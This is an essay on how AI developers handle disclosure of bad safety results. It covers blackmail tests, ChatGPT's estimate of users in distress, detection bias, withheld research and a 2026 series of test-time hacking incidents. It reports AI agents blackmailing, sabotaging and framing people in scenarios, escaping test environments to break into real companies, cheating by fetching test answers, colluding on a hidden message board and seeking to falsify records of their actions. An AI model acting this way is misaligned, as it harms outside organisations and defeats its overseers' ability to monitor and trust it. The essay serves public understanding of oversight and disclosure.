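*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) explained what Anthropic thought had gone wrong. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats. When the model had to act on its own with software tools, it seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction.

They tried the obvious remedy on Claude Sonnet 4, training it on scenarios like the test. They measured its average rate of misbehavior across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Another method worked as well as the largest set of such examples with about a 28th of the data.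 It used conversations in which Claude gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, which looked nothing like the test.

The difference matters to anyone reading a later system card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the next large model. Bad publicity over a number gives a developer a strong reason to improve it, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that doing so directly can hide the wider problem. They say Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero, and the later models' scores are more reassuring because those models did not have that training.

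Publication probably did not cause the repair, because Anthropic had found the problem during its own tests and would have had reason to fix it anyway. But publication let outsiders check whether it had done so.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) introduced even the good news of a fix by reminding readers that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail. Anthropic has kept publishing alarming results, though. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported new kinds of misbehaviour in models from Anthropic and five other developers, and warned readers not to use the rates as a ranking.

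### From 0.15% to more than a million people

OpenAI's case differs because its figure came from real conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations showed signs of three kinds of trouble. OpenAI gave only percentages in this announcement, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so anyone could work out the number of people:

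| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

The groups overlap, so the counts can't be added together. TechBriefly turned the first row into a headline, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). heise online's *ChatGPT* went further and referred to "millions of people", which the estimate doesn't support for any one week.

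A count makes a large company look worse than a small one. Suppose a rival had 20 million weekly users and a rate of 0.30%, twice OpenAI's. Its count would be 60,000, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and it would get a much milder headline.

The count also looks more precise than it is. OpenAI warned that a system that searches for something so rare will flag some conversations by mistake, but it didn't publish its error rates, so readers can't correct for them. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose 0.10% of users, or 800,000 people, really showed these signs in a week. If the system caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 640,000 people correctly and about 560,000 by mistake. The total would be 1.2 million, or 0.15% of users, but almost half of those people wouldn't have shown the signs, and the system would have missed 160,000 who did.

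The 0.15% figure describes ChatGPT's users, not its failures. People think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, so the figure can't show whether talking to ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. Judging that requires knowing how the model replied. OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version.

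OpenAI was much more candid about how many of its users were in distress than about how often ChatGPT responded badly to them. Taking 9% of 1.2 million doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week, because OpenAI had chosen test cases that its models handled badly. OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. For ordinary use it published only a relative improvement, estimating that bad responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65%. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

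### Lawsuits before and after the estimate

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, two months before the company published its estimate. Raine, who was 16, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said it was "deeply saddened" and was working on better ways to detect distress, according to Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reported that seven more lawsuits followed in November.

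The estimate probably didn't prompt the November lawsuits, which came only days later, because lawyers usually need longer than that to prepare a case. Axios' *Study* (2026) notes that Google also faces lawsuits over suicides, so publishing an estimate isn't what gets a developer sued. The estimate may still help people who sue OpenAI, since it shows that the company knew the scale of the problem by October 2025.

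The Raine case also meant that OpenAI had less to lose by publishing its estimate. The subject was already public, much as with Google's workforce figures in 2014, so silence offered little protection. By publishing, OpenAI could at least present the estimate alongside its improvements. The estimate appears in the middle of an announcement about a better model and the more than 170 clinicians who had helped with it.

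Rivals gave readers little to compare with the 0.15% figure. Anthropic had reported in June 2025 that about 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship, but that figure counted conversations rather than people and covered far more than suicide. Anthropic seems able to produce a comparable figure, since it later scanned its users' chats for an outside study of mental-health conversations.

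### What outside tests found

The outside study came from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that investigates how AI systems behave. In August 2026 it published tests of 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic sent anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google also gave Transluce special access so it could study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that outsiders usually test.

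Newer models almost never encouraged suicide explicitly. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reported that two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats, and that Chinese models did worse overall. Most models would still help with a farewell note or a story about the user's own suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sometimes they supplied the harmful text in the same reply that urged the user to get support.

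Other outsiders found that OpenAI's newer models compared well. Mpathic's suicide test used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that Mpathic gave its top score to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but praised GPT-5.2 for consistently avoiding harmful responses. Researchers in New York and London tested five models on a simulated user with delusions. According to IBTimes UK, xAI's Grok advocated the user's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs. However, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research showing that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer people to help.

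These tests suggest that OpenAI's older models had a serious problem, but so did at least one major rival's. OpenAI, which published first, could later welcome an independent report as evidence of "encouraging progress", which means more to readers who know about the earlier problem. But the tests compare how models respond, not how many users are in distress, so nobody can yet tell whether 0.15% is high for a chatbot.

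### How publishing first might pay

People often forgive a fault more easily when they hear of it from the person responsible. Psychologists call this "stealing thunder". In 1993 Kipling Williams and colleagues ran mock trials in which jurors heard a damaging fact from the opposing lawyer, first from the side it damaged, or not at all. The fact did less harm when the side it damaged raised it first.

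Jurors responded better to a confession than to exposure, but those who never heard the fact had nothing to hold against anyone. So disclosing first makes sense for AI developers mainly when the news is likely to come out anyway. If publishing a result harms a developer by 2 units and exposure by someone else harms it by 5, publishing is better only when the chance of exposure is above 40%.

That chance was probably high for OpenAI's general problem, because a lawsuit was already under way, although only OpenAI could calculate the 0.15%. It was lower for Anthropic's blackmail result, because an outsider would have had to think of the scenario. But Palisade's test of o3 shows that outsiders were looking for similar behaviour, and they get better at finding it as more of them look.

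The first developer to publish may also get to decide what others have to measure, which seems easier if it releases its test along with its result. Before the launch of Opus 4, Michael Gerstenhaber of Anthropic told Goldman that the company wanted to put "pressure on all the labs" in a "race to the top". Anthropic had some success. It released the code for its 16-model study, and blackmail became a familiar test for AI agents. OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to the standard tests for its future models, but Transluce, Mpathic and the university researchers built their own tests.

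Candour might help with hiring too. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. But he joined before the blackmail report, so his move is at most evidence that a general reputation for safety attracts researchers. People also left Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, the head of its safeguards research, who resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Two cases are too few to tell whether publishing bad results attracts more researchers than it drives away.

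The commercial argument is that businesses will buy from a supplier that finds problems before they do. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers on the 16-model study, told VentureBeat that it "helps us make businesses aware of these potential risks". But his main advice to companies was to be careful about how much access they give AI agents and to keep people watching them, which might lead customers to use Claude less, at least at first.

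### The charge that alarm is marketing

Some readers see alarming results as advertising, because a model that can plot against an engineer sounds powerful and a company that warns about it sounds responsible. Some also accuse developers of trying to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that only large companies can afford.

A quotation reproduced in Willison (2026) gives these suspicions some support. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Anthropic's system card describes the exercise more neutrally, as part of a first broad assessment of the model's behaviour.

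A result chosen for effect can still be true. Anthropic explained how it had constrained the scenario, let others repeat the follow-up study and reported that its own model was among the worst. The more reasonable complaint is about emphasis. *Good Models, Bad Choices* argued that if it takes a skilled team to make a model attempt blackmail, and nobody has seen it in real use, today's models are fairly safe. A developer that wanted readers to reach that conclusion would have chosen a less dramatic example.

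A company may try to persuade policymakers of a danger because it believes in the danger or because it hopes regulation will burden its competitors. It would behave in much the same way in either case. Seeking rules that exempted its own products would be stronger evidence that it wanted an advantage, but the blackmail report contains no evidence that the company did this.

The marketing charge fits OpenAI's estimate poorly, because learning that a million of a chatbot's users may be suicidal is unlikely to attract customers. But OpenAI did present the estimate favourably, and it might not have made the announcement when it did if it had no improvement to report.

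If Anthropic did gain from alarming people, the blackmail rate wasn't entirely bad for it, and other developers can't expect the same benefit. Anthropic sells itself as the careful company, so an alarming result fits its image. The same result might only hurt a company that advertises speed or low prices. The suspicion that a developer publishes such results for profit also does harm. In later mock trials, stealing thunder stopped working once the opposing lawyer told the jurors that it was a tactic. A developer under that suspicion may therefore get the alarming headlines but no credit for being open.

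### What happened to sales and trust

Goldman described Anthropic as a $60 billion company in May 2025. By the following February, according to Green, it was seeking a reported valuation of $350 billion, nearly six times as much. The blackmail headlines may have hurt Anthropic, but investors still wanted to buy in.

But we can't conclude from the rise in Anthropic's valuation that publishing the result helped the company. On the day Anthropic published the blackmail result, it also released models that outperformed OpenAI's latest in a test of software engineering, as Fortune reported. Customers who wanted a model that was better at programming had a reason to buy Claude even if the headlines worried them. Nor could anyone detect a moderate loss from the valuation. If the blackmail report had made Anthropic worth 5% less than it would otherwise have been, its value would have grown 5.8-fold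 instead of 6.1-fold.

Researchers who study earnings warnings can watch a company's share price on the day of the announcement, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares in 2025. Complaints on social media show that some people were angry, but not whether they were customers or whether they left. A trust survey taken before and after publication would be better evidence if it also covered rivals, because opinion of every AI company may have shifted in those months.

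An experiment could separate the causes more cleanly. Researchers could show business buyers two similar AI suppliers, randomly attach the 84% result to one, and record which supplier each buyer chooses. Some buyers would see no safety result for the rival, and others would see a comparable one. If the publisher lost customers only when the rival had published nothing, that would be direct evidence of a first-publisher disadvantage. If it lost just as many either way, the bad result would be driving customers away regardless of what the rival had published, and waiting for a rival to publish wouldn't help.

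## How measuring more can make a company look worse

A developer that looks harder for problems usually finds more of them. Even if it doesn't publish the findings, an employee can leak them or a court can order the developer to hand them over. Readers may then compare it with a rival that has no findings because it never looked. A developer may therefore have a reason not to test at all.

### Ninety problems against thirty

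Suppose company A's AI model has 100 safety problems and A detects 90 of them. Company B's model has 300 problems, and B detects 30. If both companies publish everything they find, B's model will look safer, even though it has three times as many problems.

This is detection bias, in which a difference in how hard people look is mistaken for a difference in how much there is to find. The comparison becomes even more misleading if each company fixes the problems it finds, because A's model then has 10 left and B's has 270.

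A reader who knew the detection rates could correct for them by dividing the number of problems found by the rate, so 90 found at a rate of 0.9 implies about 100 in total, and 30 found at a rate of 0.1 implies about 300. But a company rarely knows its own detection rate, because that depends on the problems it missed. It can estimate the rate by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 60 problems, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, then the second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the problems, there are about 100 in total. This estimate is too low if both teams find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones, which seems likely.

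Detection bias is most obvious in counts from real use, such as incidents or banned accounts. A planned test has a known number of attempts, but its results still depend on how strong the developer chooses to make the attacks. Anthropic's browser figures got much worse in May 2026 mainly because it had paid for better attackers.

### Hospitals that scan for blood clots

Researchers have measured detection bias most carefully in medicine. Surgery can cause blood clots, and American hospitals' clot rates are public. Doctors find many clots by scanning for them, and some hospitals scan far more than others.

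Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, examined insurance claims for 954,926 surgical discharges from 2,786 hospitals. All the patients had Medicare, the US public insurance that mainly covers older people, and had undergone one of 11 major operations. The researchers compared hospitals by how often they scanned, and separately by a quality score based on features such as size and accreditations. They adjusted the clot rates for patients' risk:

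| | Lowest quarter of hospitals | Highest quarter of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| **Grouped by scanning** | | |
| Scans per 1,000 discharges | 32 | 167 |
| Clots per 1,000 discharges | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| **Grouped by quality score** | | |
| Followed guidance on preventing clots | 93.3% | 95.5% |
| Clots per 1,000 discharges | 4.8 | 6.4 |

Hospitals whose patients get more clots have more reason to scan, which could explain the link between scans and clots. But it doesn't easily explain why the hospitals with the highest quality scores recorded a third more clots, even though they did slightly more to prevent them.

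Those hospitals might have treated patients who were sicker in ways that insurance claims don't capture, and critics questioned the risk adjustment. Many of the same researchers then used clinical data in *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014). Chung, Ju and colleagues wrote in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* (2015) that several studies had demonstrated the bias, and asked how often it led people to misjudge a hospital.

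*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of patients with severe brain injuries, found a similar pattern. Where doctors tested only patients they suspected of having a clot, 5.5% had one. The rate was 15.1% in a group that had a routine scan on the seventh day and 20.7% in a group scanned twice a week. The two higher rates each come from a single group of patients, so their exact values are uncertain.

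According to the review, routine scanning finds more clots in the deep veins but hasn't reduced the number that reach the lungs. This may be because some of the extra clots are harmless, or because doctors are reluctant to give blood thinners to people with brain injuries. Thorough AI testing could similarly turn up many failures that matter little or that the developer can't fix. A company that finds many problems may therefore be careful without having a safer product.

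### Cars that report their own crashes

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. These systems steer and control the car's speed while the driver watches the road. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, according to a 2026 report by the National Transportation Safety Board. Nine other carmakers had reported fewer than ten each.

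Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford filed 35 reports and learned of crashes mostly in other ways. In early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles, and three people died. Ford heard about one crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and about the other a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars sent the company some driving data, but not whether an airbag had gone off.

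NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) warned that a carmaker with better data might report more crashes simply because it knew about more of them. It also noted that the counts aren't adjusted for how many cars each company has on the road or how far those cars are driven.

The NTSB's percentages allow a rough check on how much of the gap comes from automatic data. Without those reports, Tesla would have about 415 and all the other companies together about 320. Tesla's share falls from 85% to 56%, so automatic data explains a lot of the difference but not all of it. The rest could reflect more cars, more use of the system, or more crashes per mile. (Tesla would also have heard about some of the other crashes from drivers, so 56% is probably too low.)

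Tesla complained about the comparison. MPR News' *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025) reported that Rohan Patel, a former Tesla vice president, said "erroneous data that lacks context" was confusing the public and that the rate of crashes was low. Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the reporting requirement, but NHTSA kept it, with changes, and has since proposed extending it for three years.

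Tesla's point about the raw counts was fair, but it isn't a good argument for collecting less data. The reports helped regulators build the case for a recall of Tesla's Autopilot system, and Tesla could have answered its critics by releasing enough data to calculate comparable crash rates. Even Tesla, which measures the most, may miss some of the worst crashes, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, as Senator Markey's office noted in a letter to NHTSA.

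### Mark Zuckerberg's email

The hospital and crash figures show that measuring more can make an organisation look worse, but not that anyone measures less as a result. A private email by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, shows that he at least considered measuring less for this reason.

On 14 September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on leaked research by Facebook, now Meta, in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Keeping the research internal hadn't protected the company. The next day, Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives that the events had made him consider whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues".

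Mark Zuckerberg's email became public in February 2026 through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accuses Meta of misleading people about how safe its platforms are for teenagers. The Verge's report, *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, quotes it. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube, Twitter and Snap took a similar approach to lesser degrees. Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies, he wrote, which "makes it seem like there's more of that behavior on our platforms". He also complained that the media used Meta's research to accuse it of not doing enough, when he thought Meta deserved credit for studying the problems.

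At least two executives wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to areas where a problem clearly correlated with use of Meta's products. That limit would have made Meta less likely to discover a harm it didn't already suspect. David Ginsberg largely agreed with Olivan and said the work was important for making a good product, apart from any social goals.

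A few days later, Guy Rosen, another executive, set out a range of options. The mildest was to centralise the teams that studied sensitive topics, so that Meta could better control who saw their work. The most extreme was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when necessary. The executives recommended centralising, and Meta did so.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told The Verge that the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to make improvements such as special accounts for teenagers. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's question more bluntly, as whether Meta should stop researching mental-health harms. The documents show that Meta considered stopping, but not that it did.

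The comparison with Apple is also weak. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* objected that Apple doesn't run a social network, while Meta runs the two largest. Apple's iMessage is end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in a conversation can read the messages. Apple would therefore report less abuse than Meta even if both companies tried equally hard to find it.

However, a company partly chooses how much abuse it can detect. In 2023, Meta employees warned that 7.5 million reports of child sexual abuse a year could disappear once the company encrypted Messenger, according to IBTimes UK's *Unsealed Court Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse*. Meta's count would fall even if the amount of abuse stayed the same. Encryption also protects users' privacy, so this doesn't show that Meta introduced it to improve its figures.

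The lawsuit illustrates the risk that worried Zuckerberg. New Mexico alleges that Meta broke consumer protection law by failing to disclose what it knew, and jurors watched a deposition about what executives had learned from internal research (Lee, 2026, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*). Without that research, the state would have had less evidence of what Meta knew.

### Papers that Google DeepMind held back

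In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's AI research company, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that researchers now needed several approvals and that some papers faced a six-month embargo.

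Much of this was meant to keep useful ideas from competitors. But the scientists also said that DeepMind had held back research that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. It allegedly blocked one paper that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4 and another on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, the company also said that it still published hundreds of papers a year, that researchers learned early on under the new process which work they could publish, and that it followed responsible disclosure for vulnerabilities. Responsible disclosure gives the affected company time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, which could explain a delay to the ChatGPT paper but not a permanent block.

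If the scientists described the Gemini paper correctly, it is an example of selective disclosure. It may not have contained a safety result, since a comparison with GPT-4 could be about ability alone. The ChatGPT paper did concern safety, and blocking it is puzzling because Google would normally gain from a rival's bad result. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind wanted to avoid seeming "hostile". It may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing Gemini's flaws, in which case both companies would do better by not exposing each other's. Any such understanding didn't cover the whole industry, since Anthropic published its blackmail tests of rivals' models, including Google's and OpenAI's, that June.

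Strict vetting can also stop research before it starts. One anonymous scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". A researcher who expects DeepMind to block any paper critical of Gemini has a good reason to study something else. DeepMind's early guidance may save researchers from wasted effort, as the company says, but it could also prevent research the public would have wanted. The accounts include no example of a study that researchers abandoned for this reason.

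Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the week before the Financial Times article but published the model's safety report late, another case of a company having results before the public could see them. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The delay alone doesn't show that Google disliked the results.

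A decision not to run a test is much harder for outsiders to discover than a late report. Meta's discussion became public more than four years later, and only because a state sued. If an AI developer has had a similar discussion, the evidence is probably in private messages too.

Some developers have also deliberately looked for bad results. After its model scored 0% on an older prompt injection test, Anthropic asked for a stronger attacker. OpenAI built a system to estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal intent, a number it must have known would look bad. Other incentives can therefore outweigh the incentive not to measure.

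### Three ways to avoid a bad number

A company that fears a bad number can avoid measuring, measure without keeping a record, or keep the result private. A rule that requires publication works very differently in each case:

| Response | Effect of a rule that requires publication | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Not measuring | None, because there is no result | A duty to run particular tests |
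| Measuring without a record | The rule may apply, but is hard to enforce | A duty to keep records |
| Measuring without publishing | The rule applies directly | A way to find out that the result exists |

The crash-reporting rule is an example of the first gap. A carmaker has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* points out that a carmaker that collects no crash data may therefore have nothing to report. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any carmaker technically able to get the data. The NTSB goes further and recommends requiring new cars with these systems to notify the manufacturer of every reportable crash.

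A company may lack records for innocent reasons. American rules don't require cars to record whether a driver-assistance system was on, and the investigators of the two Ford crashes relied mostly on data that Ford had chosen to record. But a company that fears lawsuits may prefer to discuss a result in a meeting instead of writing it down. The subject line of Zuckerberg's email included "privileged and confidential", a label that companies often use to keep legal advice out of court. The label didn't keep this email secret, and other executives may have learned from that to write less. For AI developers, this is mainly a concern with informal testing, such as an employee trying a few attacks by hand, because automated tests usually produce logs.

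A rule that requires developers to publish results but not to run tests could discourage testing. Suppose a test would let a developer fix a flaw and avoid 3 units of later losses, but a bad result would cause a loss of 10 units if it became public. If an unpublished result has a 20% chance of leaking, the expected loss is 2 units, so the developer runs the test. If a new law then requires it to publish every result, the loss from a bad result rises to 10 units. A developer that expects a bad result will therefore stop testing, and the flaw will remain.

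The law would do less damage if publishing became less of a burden once every developer had to do it. In this example, the burden would have to fall from 10 to below 3. Legal protection for developers that report problems could reduce it further. But a developer that ran the test could still look worse than rivals that skipped it, because they would have no results to publish.

Requiring every developer to run the same test removes that advantage, though a developer could still run it badly. A weaker rule would require each developer to list the standard tests it had not run. Readers could then tell whether a developer had skipped a test or withheld the result, which they can't do in Dye's model, and could ask why it skipped the test.

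## What followed when one developer disclosed break-ins during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems during testing. Within two months Anthropic, Meta and Google had acknowledged similar break-ins by their own models. If a first disclosure makes later ones easier, the effect should be visible here.

### The order of the disclosures

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent had got into some of the company's internal data. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. The press was already covering the breach (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026) when OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had broken in.

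On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the attack came from GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, during an internal hacking test with some safeguards off. It called these findings preliminary. A week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and a few more during other tests.

Anthropic then searched its own records, starting on 23 July. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access. The environment belonged to Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for several developers.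 Anthropic published a long account of each case on 30 July. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed incidents from its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test in which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

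OpenAI (2026) confirmed its two cases the same day and disclosed another. In Irregular's test environment, one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website that happened to share a name with the test's fictional target.

Meta followed later that week. It said that Irregular's misconfiguration had let one of Meta's models exploit a flaw in another company's service (*Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, a Reuters report in Claims Journal). The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the model had also altered that company's internal systems. Robinson (2026), who compared the cases on 10 August, noted that Meta hadn't confirmed this or released a full incident report.

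Frontier Security, an outside American testing firm, revealed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had fetched a test's answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. The model cheated, but it didn't break into anyone's systems. Robinson points out that this wasn't an escape either, because the test's network settings allowed access to GitHub.

Google was the last to disclose. On 18 September, Bloomberg reported that Google had confirmed that in May Gemini broke into three companies' systems. Constantin (2026) adds in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular then described the cases it had been involved in at all four developers as one issue, and said it had told the developers in late July.

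The organisations differed in how long they took to publish, and in who else could have exposed them:

| Disclosure | Learned of it | Published | Who else knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 21 July | Victim, law enforcement and press knew of the attack, but not its source |
| Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | Irregular and two victims, because Anthropic told them |
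| AISI | 28 July | 4 August | GitHub and the two developers, because AISI told them |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | 29 July | 4 August | Irregular and affected parties |
| Meta | Late July | Week of 3 August | Irregular and The Information's sources |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | Irregular and affected parties |

### Headlines, letters and calls for testimony

OpenAI faced the most serious official response. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company that it may have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, and Representative Greg Casar wanted both chief executives to testify.

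Critics also treated the two companies alike. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that both companies were moving too fast and "not taking the time to do things well". Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, complained that developers didn't monitor their own tests.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) uses the incidents to argue for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license outside organisations to check developers' safety work. The White House was also discussing a testing framework with AI companies that week, but the president had ordered the framework in June, before the disclosures.

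OpenAI published first, but its incident was also the worst, so publishing first may not be why the attorneys general singled it out. Its models had found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to get out of their test environment, while Claude had used a connection that somebody left open by mistake. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes the two incidents as "not of the same gravity". Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything, so much of OpenAI's legal risk came from the attack itself.

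Anthropic benefited from having something to compare its incidents with. It commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own cases differed. For example, the connection was open, and its newest model stopped once it identified the target as real. The programmer Willison (2026) called Anthropic's incidents similar to OpenAI's, "albeit less impressive".

Other readers were less generous. Fortune headlined Chan (2026) *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, which contradicted Anthropic's statement that Claude had never deliberately tried to escape. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the announcement was a "real worry or marketing", the same suspicion that followed the blackmail test. Anthropic also weakened its own favourable comparison in a follow-up, which reported that in a simulation of one of the incidents, two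 newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates".

The cases from Irregular's environment allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because the same misconfiguration caused all of them. Anthropic published first, on 30 July, so it had no earlier case from that environment to cite in its defence. The companies that came later could cite Anthropic's. Meta said its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, and later said that Google's wasn't "a materially separate incident".

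The defence doesn't seem to have softened the headlines much. Reuters wrote in its headline that a Meta model "hacks another company", and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* was just as blunt. Unlike the others, Google was also criticised for disclosing late, which was the main subject of Constantin's article.

Even these cases weren't equally serious. In Anthropic's, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data, and malware it had uploaded ran on 15 real systems. Google said its model had guessed passwords and that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped". This difference could explain why Google faced a milder reaction, if it did.

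AISI's report shows that the publisher doesn't always take the blame. AISI had left the internet connection on and hadn't told the agents what they could use it for, which it admitted. But the headline of Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* named the two developers. The report also gave readers a rare comparison of rival models on one test. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, and in one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, or 3%. (Most of Mythos 5's actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the gap may be partly luck.)

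### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which was further than its rivals had gone by then. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. The number of agent transcripts they could study rose from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it let them use about $400,000 worth of its AI services for free.

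Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted it.

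Their 91-page report, published on 26 August together with a 37-page report by OpenAI, made the incident look worse. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions.

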